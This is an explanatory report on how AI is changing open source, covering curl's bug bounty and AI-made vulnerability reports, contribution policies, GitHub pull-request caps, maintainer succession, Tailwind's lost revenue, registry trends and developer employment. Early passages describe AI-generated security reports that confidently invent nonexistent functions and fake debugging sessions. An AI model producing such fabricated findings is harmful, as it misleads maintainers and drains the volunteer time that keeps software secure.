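For six years curl paid a bounty for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (September 2025) that the project was getting three or four reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, and a single report could take several of them hours or days. Most reports did not describe a security problem. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports pushed the share of valid ones down from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Stenberg's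 slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include one such report, which politely and confidently describes a function that doesn't exist and includes a made-up debugging session showing a crash.

The project decided in January 2026 to end the bounty. It closed the bounty on 1 February and stopped using HackerOne, the website that had handled the reports, but returned to the site in March. Stenberg announced in April that the slop had gone (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). In October he wrote that almost all the "stupidity and lies" had stopped since the spring, even though every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI (*ignore the slop*, 2026). The reports were usually accurate and often included working code to trigger the bug, but they were repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

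Better AI models are more likely than the end of curl's bounty to be the main cause of the shift in its reports. Ending the payments may have driven off some of the people who were guessing, but Kroah-Hartman noticed the same shift in reports to the Linux kernel at about the same time, and curl's bounty can't have affected those.

The improvement didn't reduce the work. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg's report from May that curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In the middle of October, curl got about 10 a day for several days in a row. If each took three hours, the low end of Stenberg's range, a week at that rate would take 210 hours, or 30 for each member of a seven-person team. At the previous autumn's rate of three or four a week, each member would have needed about an hour and a half a week. Stenberg's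 wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

Stenberg rejects advice to ignore anything made with AI because, he says, a real vulnerability endangers curl's users no matter who or what found it. Several members of the team also sell support for curl, and their customers pay for secure releases. A maintainer can close a doubtful pull request in ten seconds and lose only a feature, but closing a doubtful security report may leave a vulnerability in billions of devices. A report he can recognize as false takes him less work than a true one, which he has to understand, grade, fix and announce.

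Volume matters less when the people who find the flaws also help fix them. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a year of cooperation with Aisle, a security company whose engineers use AI to search curl's code. They found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, and wrote several dozen commits to the project. Stenberg calls the experience entirely positive and credits it with curl fixing vulnerabilities faster than ever.

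His account of Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities, is more mixed. curl had asked to join, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 reports in a single e-mail. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's team judged five to be low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. This is excellent by the standard of 2025, since 41 of the 45 pointed to something real. But 80% were ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of that gap comes from curl's decision to set a higher bar for what it counts as a vulnerability.

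Stenberg also notes that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into. Someone who reports a failure has at least shown that it happens, as the shipping programmer did with her delivery dates. A scanner reads the code and finds possible failures, many of which never happen. Some of OSS-Scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

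curl's pull requests have changed too. In Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026, he reported a steep rise over the previous month in those made with AI, some of them good. Many came with long generated explanations, and he suspected that the senders didn't understand their own changes. curl now allows each contributor two open pull requests at a time, with or without AI. Since 26 October it has also handled low and medium vulnerabilities in public, partly so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. On 18 November, 11 of the problems that OSS-Scanner had found were still waiting for a fix, and Stenberg was thinking about leaving the programme if its findings stayed so trivial.

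## Can projects restrict outsiders and still renew themselves?

curl and DataFusion still accept code from strangers but limit how much each person can have waiting for review. Other projects have stricter rules, and a few have stopped taking outside code. These rules save reviewers time, but they may also keep out future maintainers. Apart from founders and company staff, most maintainers began as outsiders whose first pull request somebody took the time to read.

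### What projects ask of contributors

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub for rules about AI in contributions and found them in 245, about one in eight. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 policies by hand. The table gives an example of each main response.

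| Response | Example | How many of the 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors must disclose AI use | Deno, which runs JavaScript programs | 137 (49%) |
| Contributors must understand and check the change | Rust Analyzer, which helps people write code in the Rust language | 189 (67%) |
| Cap on open pull requests | Kilo Code, a coding agent (three at a time) | 3 |
| Newcomers need a maintainer to vouch for them | Ghostty, a terminal program | 9 restrict new or outside contributors in some way |
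| Ban on AI-written code | Zig, a programming language | 42 (15%) |
| No outside code | PocketBase, a server program for small apps | 3 |

Of the 281 written policies, 83% permit or encourage AI-written code, usually if a person takes an active part. Deno's maintainers don't penalise people for using AI, but they reject pull requests if they suspect someone has hidden it. Newcomers to Ghostty need a maintainer to vouch for them once, and can then send pull requests without asking again. InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* quotes Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls the project's strictness "an anti-idiot stance" and says many of its maintainers use AI every day.

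Projects' rules on crediting AI tools differ so much that a contributor who follows one project's rules can break another's. RustPython's maintainers want a line in each commit that begins "Assisted-by" and forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add automatically. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove AI co-author lines and take responsibility for every line of code. Linux's developers no longer ask for the model's name, because they don't want to advertise the companies that sell the models.

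In 91 policies, maintainers also reserve the right to close poor AI-made pull requests with little or no review. In 39 they threaten to ban the sender, and in 26 they refuse agents that work without human supervision. These counts don't show how often maintainers enforce the rules. The count of three caps is probably too low, because a project can now set a cap on GitHub without mentioning it in a policy.

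Maintainers are often stricter about AI-written communication than about AI-written code. Hora and colleagues found that 28% of the policies forbid contributors to use AI when talking to maintainers, twice as many as allow it. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, studied the policies of 209 projects and found that several scientific Python libraries, including NumPy and SciPy, accept disclosed AI code but refuse bug reports written by AI. Their explanation is that tests can expose bad code, while an invented bug looks real until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it.

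### Limits built into GitHub

GitHub has turned some of these rules into settings. In February 2026 it let projects switch pull requests off or accept them only from people with permission to change the code, as *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) explains. It added the cap on open pull requests in June, as *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes. Anyone who reaches the cap has to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count toward the cap, but pull requests opened by the person's AI agent do. Maintainers can exempt people they trust.

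In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026), Edouard Choinière told the steering committee of GRASS GIS, a mapping program, how he had capped each user's open pull requests. He exempted nobody, so that the cap would still apply if somebody hijacked a regular contributor's account.

In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a developer of the agent project AutoGPT says the limit has made his team want to review again, because they know a contributor hasn't opened five or ten worthless pull requests at once. GitHub chose the testimonials itself and published no figures on whether queues got shorter.

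Caps stop people who send many pull requests to one project, but most senders of slop don't do that. The 1,786 flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts. Even a lifetime limit of one pull request per account across all projects would have stopped only 712 of them, or 40%. Real caps would stop fewer, because each applies to one project and lets an account open another pull request whenever one closes. GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one project doesn't stop a person who sends pull requests to hundreds, and says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

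Caps on open pull requests do little harm to newcomers, because a beginner needs only one. Filtering by account age is riskier. GitHub plans to let projects automatically exempt people who have an old enough account, belong to the organisation, or have already had a pull request merged there. A student who joined GitHub last month would fail all three tests. The contributor who sent Neil three typo corrections would pass an age test, even though their account had been almost idle since 2018.

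Nobody has measured how many real newcomers such a filter shuts out. The harm depends mostly on what happens to newcomers who fail it. If a project only limits new accounts to two open pull requests or reviews their work more slowly, a patient beginner can still get in. But if nobody reads her pull requests, she can't build the record that would exempt her from the filter.

### What maintainers say they would adopt

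Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about their defences against slop and identified 11 strategies. They then asked 229 people who work on open source how likely they would be to adopt each one. The researchers used the interviews to estimate the effort each strategy requires.

| Strategy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests and security checks | Low | 73% |
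| Close pull requests with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by account age, size and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
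| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Rely on verified identity or a member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share out sorting and review among more people | High | 34% |

Every high-effort strategy has less support than any low- or medium-effort one. Sharing out the review work has the least support, though it would most directly give more people experience of a maintainer's work. Its low support is understandable, since a project short of reviewers also lacks people to train new ones. The survey measures willingness to adopt a strategy, not whether it works, and some respondents were contributors who wouldn't run it themselves.

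Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap". Restricting outside contributions takes little effort and helps at once, but it most affects clumsy first attempts, which projects used to welcome. The damage shows only later, because contributors take a long time to become maintainers. The researchers recommend asking contributors why a change is needed and which alternatives they tried. Someone who has worked on the problem can answer quickly, while someone sending pull requests in bulk would have to stop and think, or have an agent answer. The researchers don't know how soon agents will be able to answer such questions convincingly.

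### Reports welcome, code declined

Some maintainers who use AI heavily have concluded that they no longer need other people's code. In *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, Robles and German (2026) use the term "stewardship community" for a project in which a small group writes and merges all the code, mostly by directing agents, while everyone else can report bugs, test, and propose or discuss changes. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests, and the developers of Symfony Language Tools have switched them off. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose code is public, takes outside code only by invitation. Robles and German count Ghostty as a milder form.

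The case for the model depends on how long a fix takes. When a maintainer needed 6 hours to fix a bug by hand, a stranger's patch that took 2 hours to review could save her time. If an agent cuts her own work on the fix to 1 hour, including checking, reviewing outside patches takes longer than fixing the bugs herself, even if she merges every patch. She still needs outsiders to report bugs and explain how the bugs affect them.

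Steve Ruiz, who runs the drawing tool tldraw, began to question the value of outside code after his own AI scripts filed badly written issues, according to InfoQ. Contributors fed these issues to their AI tools, which produced pull requests for problems that didn't exist. The project now automatically closes all outside pull requests. If writing code is the easy part, Ruiz asked, "why would I want someone else to write it?"

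The model also limits users. Someone who needs a feature that the maintainers don't care about can no longer write it and hope they accept it. She can only ask for it or keep a private copy with her change, as de Icaza's team does with Godot. In June, GitHub also let projects restrict who can open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026). A project that restricted both pull requests and issues would lose the reports that the stewardship model depends on.

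Robles and German take the term from institutions such as land trusts, which look after land on behalf of a community. They point out that a land trust treats finding and training its next stewards as part of its job. Open-source projects have seldom had to, because maintainers found and trained successors while reviewing strangers' code. If a project stops taking strangers' code, or takes it only by invitation, its maintainers have to choose successors from the people they notice. People tend to notice and trust others like themselves, so the group of maintainers may become narrower. The researchers don't propose reopening unrestricted pull requests, which would bring back the work of reviewing them, and they leave open where the next maintainers will come from.

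A company can restrict outsiders and still renew itself more easily than a volunteer project can. OpenAI can hire replacements for the developers of Codex, but a volunteer project has nobody to hire and usually no money for hiring.

### How many newcomers a project needs

The number of newcomers a project needs each year, N, depends on how many maintainers leave (d), the share of newcomers who become core contributors (p), and the share of those who agree to take on maintenance (a):

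N = d / (p × a)

A project with ten maintainers who each stay for five years on average loses two a year. Ouf and colleagues found that about 5% of contributors to a typical conventional project reached the core within a year. If half of those become maintainers, which is an invented figure, the project needs 80 newcomers a year to replace the two who leave.

| Case | Maintainers who leave each year | Newcomers who become maintainers | Newcomers needed each year |
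|---|---|---|---|
| Open project | 2 | 2.5% | 80 |
| Newcomers learn less, so half as many continue | 2 | 1.25% | 160 |
| Maintainers burn out after two and a half years | 4 | 2.5% | 160 |
| Agents let five maintainers do the work of ten | 1 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Invited newcomers, well chosen | 2 | 10% | 20 |

An invitation-only project can therefore renew itself with few newcomers if its maintainers choose well. With a quarter as many people to look after, they could also spend four times as long on each. But they have to judge people's promise before seeing much of their work. A project that accepts only bug reports from outsiders has to judge from those, and nobody has measured how many good reporters would make good maintainers.

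Small projects are more vulnerable to bad luck. If each newcomer has a 2.5% chance of becoming a maintainer, a single maintainer who stays for five years needs 8 newcomers a year, or 40 in all, to produce one successor on average. But the chance that none of the 40 becomes a maintainer is 0.975^40, or 36%. To bring that risk down to about 5%, she would need 24 newcomers a year. That would be a lot of first attempts for the maintainer of a date package to read in her evenings.

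Zig bans AI-written contributions for similar reasons, which one of its developers explained in an essay called *Contributor Poker*. As Robles and German describe it, the Zig team treats the review of a first pull request as an investment in someone who may stay. If an AI wrote the code, the review takes just as long but reveals little about the contributor and teaches them less. So the ban is partly meant to protect the project's ability to renew itself. But it depends on people admitting that they used AI, and an analyst quoted by InfoQ expects violations to become practically impossible to detect within a year or two.

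Few of the 209 projects in Robles and German's sample have rules aimed at this problem. They chose the sample for variety, so it can't show how common such rules are in general. Seventeen projects distinguish new contributors from regular ones, and six protect "good first issues", small jobs that maintainers set aside for beginners. The developers of LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, forbid AI on those jobs because the jobs are meant for learning. Craig McLuckie, who co-founded the software company Stacklok, told InfoQ that the "good first issue" label used to attract engineers who grew into contributors, but now attracts low-quality AI code in less than 24 hours.

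### Are newcomers still arriving?

So far, newcomers don't seem to have disappeared from projects that use agents. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, compared 603 projects before and after they adopted a coding agent with similar projects that hadn't. They thought agents might take the easy jobs and leave code that is harder to read. The code became somewhat more complex, by about 11% on one measure for Python, but the number of newcomers didn't fall significantly, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before.

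Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, found a seemingly gloomier result in 11,097 projects between January 2023 and May 2026. Newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points right after a project adopted an agent and stayed lower. But the number of human contributors didn't change significantly.

Newcomers' share of pull requests can fall just because the total grows, as with GitClear's moved lines. If newcomers send 25 of every 100 pull requests, and regular contributors and their agents then add 17 more, the newcomers' share drops to about 21%. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Replacing maintainers depends more on the number of newcomers than on their share, but the share still matters if everyone is waiting for the same reviewers. Zhang and colleagues found that reviews became 5.3% deeper after adoption,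 which leaves less time for each beginner unless the reviewers work longer.

vLLM and SGLang, two projects that run AI models, have gained many contributors. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, counted the people who had pull requests merged each month. At vLLM the average rose from 12 in 2023 to 274 between January 2025 and June 2026, and at SGLang it rose from 14 in early 2024 to 186. The share of first-time authors fell from more than 60% to about 40%, but their number at vLLM rose from about 7 a month to roughly 110.

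The growth is weak evidence of AI's effect on an ordinary project, because both projects are well funded and became popular during a boom in demand for what they do, and Li and colleagues had no comparison group. Reviewers have also struggled to keep up. In an average month, vLLM used to merge 69 pull requests for every 100 opened, and now merges 54. Many of the new authors may never come back, but a project needs some of them to stay and start reviewing.

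The evidence is weakest for that last step. Fang and colleagues found that a somewhat larger share of contributors was active after projects adopted AI tools, though not in every group of projects they examined. The same few people continued to handle review and discussion. AI can help newcomers write code long before others trust them to review other people's code.

None of these studies compared projects that restrict outsiders with projects that don't. Zhang and colleagues' data end in May 2026, a month before GitHub introduced its cap, and newcomers who reach a project's core typically take between five months and more than a year to do so. A project that restricted outsiders in 2026 would probably not run short of maintainers until 2027 or later, and if agents let the remaining maintainers do more, people may not notice the shortage until one of them leaves. Researchers could compare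 projects that began restricting pull requests with similar ones that didn't, by counting how many people in each gained permission to merge over the next two or three years.

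## Has open source lost its rewards as its use grew?

Koren and colleagues argue that AI agents increase the use of open-source packages while cutting the visits, questions and recognition that reward the people who write them. The main project they use as an example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages.

### Tailwind: more installs, fewer customers

Adam Wathan started Tailwind more than nine years ago for his own projects. By 2025, 51% of respondents to a survey of web developers used it, according to Scott's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026). The toolkit has always been free. Wathan's company, Tailwind Labs, made money by selling ready-made page components and templates. By 2020 these brought in more than $2 million a year, according to PPC Land's *tech giants rush to sponsor tailwind css after devastating layoffs*. By 2024 the company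 had eight people and advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $300,000 in total pay.

People found Tailwind's paid products while reading its free documentation. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Wathan wrote in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, and that revenue was down close to 80% even though Tailwind was more popular than ever. He had just laid off three of his four engineers, which he blamed on "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". That left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder's *tailwinds shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*.

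Sponsors came forward within two days. Tailwind Labs already received about $1 million a year from corporate sponsors, roughly the pay of four engineers at the rates it had advertised, and several AI companies later added their support. It offers sponsors publicity to tens of millions of developers and direct access to its team, which may include a shared chat channel or faster bug fixes. Publicity on the website is worth less if agents visit it instead of developers, but access to the team is just as useful to a sponsor whose programmers rely on agents.

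On 9 September 2026, Tailwind Labs announced that the e-commerce company Shopify was buying it for an undisclosed price. Wathan wrote in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that Tailwind was installed more than 110 million times a week. The toolkit keeps its open-source licence and its team, but the company has closed its paid products to new customers. Shopify builds its own pages with Tailwind, so it has a reason to pay for the upkeep whether or not anyone reads the documentation.

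The outcome partly supports both sides of the argument over Koren and colleagues' paper. Tailwind's old way of earning money failed, as their model predicts. The project survived without it, as Whitacre's distinction between a project and the company that funds it would suggest. But the rescue needed a rich company that knew how much it depended on the toolkit, whereas the shipping company in the earlier example doesn't know that it uses the date package.

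### Why the sales fell so far

The lost visits account for only part of the fall in revenue. Visits fell by 40% and revenue by 80%, so each visit brought in only a third as much as before. The people who stopped visiting may have been the most likely to buy, such as programmers new to Tailwind. Some of the remaining visits may also come from AI agents, in which case visits by people have fallen by more than 40%.

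Another possible cause is that the products became less worth buying, since an agent can now build a page component in minutes. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up a software purchase because its staff could make what they needed with coding agents. This is ordinary competition, and it would have hurt a company selling templates for closed software just as much. It also calls for a different remedy, because putting the advertisements where agents' users would see them might bring back lost readers but wouldn't persuade anyone to pay for a component their agent can write.

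Tailwind's pricing also made it unusually exposed to a drop in new customers. Wathan's *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus* describes a one-time purchase with lifetime access, so the company had to find new buyers every year. In an invented example, two companies each win 1,000 new customers a year until the number drops to 200. One sells a lifetime licence for $300, and its yearly revenue falls at once by 80%, from $300,000 to $60,000. The other sells a yearly subscription that customers keep for five years, so it starts with 5,000 subscribers. A year after the drop, it still has 4,200 and has lost 16% of its revenue.

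Other maintainers depend even less on people reading their documentation. Companies that buy support from curl's developers, for example, need secure releases no matter how their programmers learn to use the software. Tailwind's case is therefore good evidence that AI can destroy a business that sells through its documentation, but weak evidence about maintainers who are paid another way or not at all.

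### The questions that stopped

The number of questions programmers post publicly has fallen much further than visits to Tailwind's documentation. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask technical questions and strangers answer them. The researchers compared it with similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and found that activity on Stack Overflow fell about 25% relative to those platforms within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

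Malo and colleagues counted 986 new questions on the site in September 2026, compared with an average of 112,934 a month in 2022, a fall of 99.1%. The number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT, by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022. At that pace, the site would still have received about 78,000 questions a month by 2026, so the earlier decline explains less than a third of the fall since 2022.

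Koren and colleagues plot Tailwind's rising downloads against the falling number of Stack Overflow questions about it. But questions have almost disappeared from the whole site, so the fall mostly reflects programmers now seeking help elsewhere and is a poor measure of how much attention Tailwind lost.

It's also unclear how much a maintainer loses when users stop asking questions. Agents that answer repetitive questions spare maintainers some of the user support that Asparouhova described, but maintainers lose evidence about what confuses people and a chance to be seen helping. For a company such as Tailwind Labs, a person looking for help was also a possible customer.

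Meanwhile, established projects have received more pull requests, and newcomers at DataFusion have multiplied. People read less and ask fewer questions but send more code. Some of that code is useful, but a maintainer who wanted recognition gets little from a stranger's unread patch. The model can't represent this change in how people take part because it assigns each user a single reward, π.

### New packages and downloads

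If the loss of rewards were already discouraging developers, fewer of them should be releasing packages. The registries show the opposite so far, at least in quantity. Malo and colleagues fitted this equation to the monthly counts for each registry:

log(count) = a + b × t + [c₁ + d₁ × (t − t₁)] + [c₂ + d₂ × (t − t₂)] + seasonal effect + noise

Here t is time and b is the growth rate before ChatGPT. The bracket with t₁ applies only from December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the bracket with t₂ only from February 2025, when coding agents arrived. The growth rate changes by d₁ at the first date and by d₂ at the second, while c₁ and c₂ allow for a sudden jump or drop at each date.

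Growth in new packages picked up after February 2025 on all four registries (PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems and Packagist). On RubyGems, which serves Ruby, the number of new packages fell by about 16% a year before ChatGPT and about 7% a year after it, but the fitted trend has more than doubled each year since February 2025. On Packagist, which serves PHP, the number was level before ChatGPT, then fell by about 6% a year until February 2025, and has since grown by about 63% a year.

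The RubyGems and Packagist figures are a weaker measure of useful software than the PyPI figures, from which the researchers could exclude projects without an early second release. For RubyGems, they could exclude only packages that the registry no longer lists, and for Packagist they had only the net increase in the total. Some of the growth on both may come from packages that developers published once and then abandoned.

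The results for downloads from npm (the JavaScript registry), PyPI and Packagist are more mixed. The table shows approximate yearly growth, calculated by adding each change estimated by Malo and colleagues to the earlier trend.

| Registry | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 78% | 18% | 114% |
| PyPI | 79% | 76% | 126% |
| Packagist | 48% | 25% | 42% |

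Growth on npm slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release and then more than recovered. Growth on PyPI hardly changed until agents arrived. On Packagist, the recovery after February 2025 isn't statistically significant.

The dates don't show what caused the changes. When the researchers allowed only one break, in December 2022, they estimated that npm downloads fell about 45% below their earlier trend as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and downloads on the other two registries more than a quarter below theirs. A chatbot couldn't have done that in its first few weeks, so growth had probably begun to slow earlier. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) puts the growth in PyPI downloads for 2025 at 50.64%, slower than the trend before ChatGPT. If both sources count downloads the same way, most of PyPI's acceleration happened in 2026.

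### Why downloads aren't users

A registry counts a download whenever a machine fetches a package, even if no person asked for it. At a hypothetical company, 20 programmers each install the date package once a month. The company's test server also reinstalls every package for each proposed change, and the programmers together propose 50 changes on each of 20 working days. The registry records 1,020 downloads of the date package that month. If agents double the number of changes, the registry records 2,020, an increase of 98%, although the company has no new users. Another company may keep its own copy of the package, so a thousand programmers there may add only one download.

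Automated installs could explain much of the recent growth in downloads. Malo and colleagues report that programmers and agents uploaded changes to public GitHub projects 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, up from an earlier average growth of 15% a year. If each upload sets off the same number of installs as before, downloads by test servers would also grow by 80% without anyone adopting a new package.

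Stars and downloads can also diverge in individual packages for reasons unrelated to agents replacing readers. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares 51 frameworks for building AI agents. LangChain is the most downloaded, with 233 million downloads a month, though these must include many repeat installs by machines. MetaGPT has the second-highest number of GitHub stars, 67,500, but only 42,000 downloads a month, because researchers copy it for experiments and few programs depend on it.

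This makes it harder to interpret the six-model experiments by Koren's team, in which often-recommended packages gained downloads without a matching gain in engagement. People who would once have read the documentation may now leave that to an agent, which would be a loss for maintainers. But the extra downloads may also come from test servers, or from people who would never have built any software without an agent. In those cases, engagement per download falls even though the maintainer has lost no readers.

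Total engagement over time is a better measure of reward than engagement per download. By that measure Tailwind lost a great deal, since its visits and revenue fell outright. The Craft suite, a set of 12 free programs meant to replace Photoshop, Word and other commercial software, shows that a project made largely with AI can still attract people. In its first 12 days, in late September and October 2026, 2,075 outsiders filed issues and 876 opened pull requests, according to Malo and colleagues. The suite also had 4.1 million file downloads, including automatic updates. Like OpenClaw, it consists of programs that people open and use by name, so it gets attention that a package buried inside another program doesn't.

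### Who pays for maintenance

Most of the money for open source comes from employers. A 2024 survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers estimated that organisations spend about $7.7 billion a year on open source, mostly as employees' time. An employee's salary doesn't depend on how many people read the documentation, so this spending is part of α, the share of maintainers' rewards that the model treats as independent of use.

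Whether $7.7 billion is enough depends on W, the yearly dollar value of the rewards that do come from direct users, including sales, job offers and reputation. If agents handle 70% of use and bring maintainers nothing, α must be at least 84% in the model to keep the number of new projects from falling. The $7.7 billion is enough for that only if W is below about $1.5 billion. Keeping users as well off as before requires an α of about 35%, so W could be as high as $14 billion. Nobody has measured W, and reputation would be hard to price.

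If W were $5 billion, maintainers would lose $3.5 billion a year as agents took over 70% of use. Since cheaper development offsets part of that loss, about $2.1 billion in new money would keep the number of new projects level. That is about 2,000 times what Tailwind's sponsors were paying it before the layoffs.

Open-source funding is also spread very unevenly. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation about $2.4 million, less than 1% of that. These totals are not maintainers' earnings, because foundations also pay for staff, events and shared services.

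Many projects can therefore be in trouble even when the average α is high. Imagine 100 projects with equal rewards, of which 84 have salaried maintainers and 16 depend entirely on direct users. The average α is 84%, but the 16 still lose 70% of their rewards. Companies are most likely to pay staff to maintain software they know they depend on, so small packages installed as dependencies of other packages are more likely to be among the 16.

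AI companies have given open-source projects money and free tools. Some sponsor Tailwind, and Anthropic's OSS-Scanner searches projects for vulnerabilities at no charge. Google reports that its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. A finished fix leaves a maintainer with less work than a vulnerability report does, but she still has to review it.

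In Koren and colleagues' model, cheaper development doesn't lead developers to share more packages, so free tools can't replace lost rewards. A maintainer who works for pleasure may still value the tools. Free access would save someone like Buytaert several thousand dollars a year, but it wouldn't pay a salary.

The proposal for AI companies to share subscription income with maintainers according to use could bring in more money, but SlashGear says the main obstacle is getting those companies to agree. The companies would also need a fair way to measure use. Payments based on downloads would favour the packages that test servers reinstall most often, and any maintainer could raise their share with a script that downloads their package repeatedly. Records of which packages agents load would be harder to fake from outside, but a package that an agent loads a hundred times while fixing one bug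 would still earn more than one it loads once and uses without trouble.

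## Are software engineers being displaced?

Most of the money for open source is employees' paid time, so its upkeep depends partly on companies continuing to employ programmers. Programmers could lose work or income to AI in several ways, and each shows up in different records. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, and in a normal year 15 leave and 15 join.

| What the company does | Engineers at year's end | Leavers | Joiners | Where else it shows |
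|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 15 | 15 | Nowhere |
| Lays off 15 people | 85 | 30 | 15 | Mass-layoff notices |
| Stops hiring | 85 | 15 | 0 | Fewer job listings, an older workforce |
| Pays less | 100 | 15 | 15 | Salary records |
| Changes the tasks | 100 | 15 | 15 | Different skills in job listings |

A count of engineers doesn't show whether a decline came from layoffs or a hiring freeze, and it doesn't measure lower pay or changed tasks. Whether companies lay off engineers or stop hiring also matters to open source, because layoffs remove people who may already maintain packages, while a freeze keeps out people who might have learned to.

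### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at US companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), by three Stanford economists, uses ADP's records to track employment by age and occupation. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers kept growing. The August 2026 update (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at companies that appear in the records every month from January 2021.

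The economists measured each occupation's exposure to AI in two ways. The main measure uses ratings from earlier research, in which GPT-4 rated how much of each task in an official US database of occupations a language model could do. The earlier researchers checked these ratings against people's. The economists combined the ratings for each occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure. Plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed group, while software developers, accountants and customer service staff are in the most exposed. The other measure uses Anthropic's data on the tasks people bring to its Claude models.

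The two measures often disagree. Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment* that only about half of the employment in one measure's top fifth is also in the other's. But both measures put more than 98% of programming jobs in the top fifth, so the choice of measure matters little for software engineers.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Relative to its November 2022 level, their employment was therefore about 19% lower in the exposed groups than in the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

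The first two versions of the paper reported declines of 13% and 16%, but these came from regressions that adjusted for changes at each company, so the three headline figures can't be read as a trend. Those regression estimates became more sensitive after the economists improved their data processing. The size of the fall also depends on how they fill in missing job titles. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers was 12% below its November 2022 level with their preferred method and 8% below it when missing titles were left blank.

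The 19% is the gap between young workers' employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, many of them outside software. It is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A person who moves from one group to the other also counts twice, because the move lowers employment in one and raises it in the other. If each group starts with 100 young workers and 10 people who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead, the gap is 18% even though total employment is unchanged. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP records fell by only 1.9%.

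Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the gap to hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so layoffs can't explain the gap, but the hiring rates of the two groups have diverged. Raymond and Dillon similarly found that large companies cut junior hiring after adopting Copilot, without an increase in departures. However, a 2026 study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues suggests higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates.

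The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation when the user hands over a whole task, and as augmentation when the user works on it with the model. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation scale. This difference shrank with age, and augmentation had no significant link with young people's employment. This is the paper's most direct evidence that AI is involved, since higher interest rates or overstaffing wouldn't obviously affect automated work more.

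### Rival explanations

Around the time ChatGPT appeared, interest rates were rising (from March 2022), technology companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic, and a US tax change made software development more expensive. The economists tested several of these explanations by adjusting for each and checking how much the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at companies in the data since 2018.

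| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
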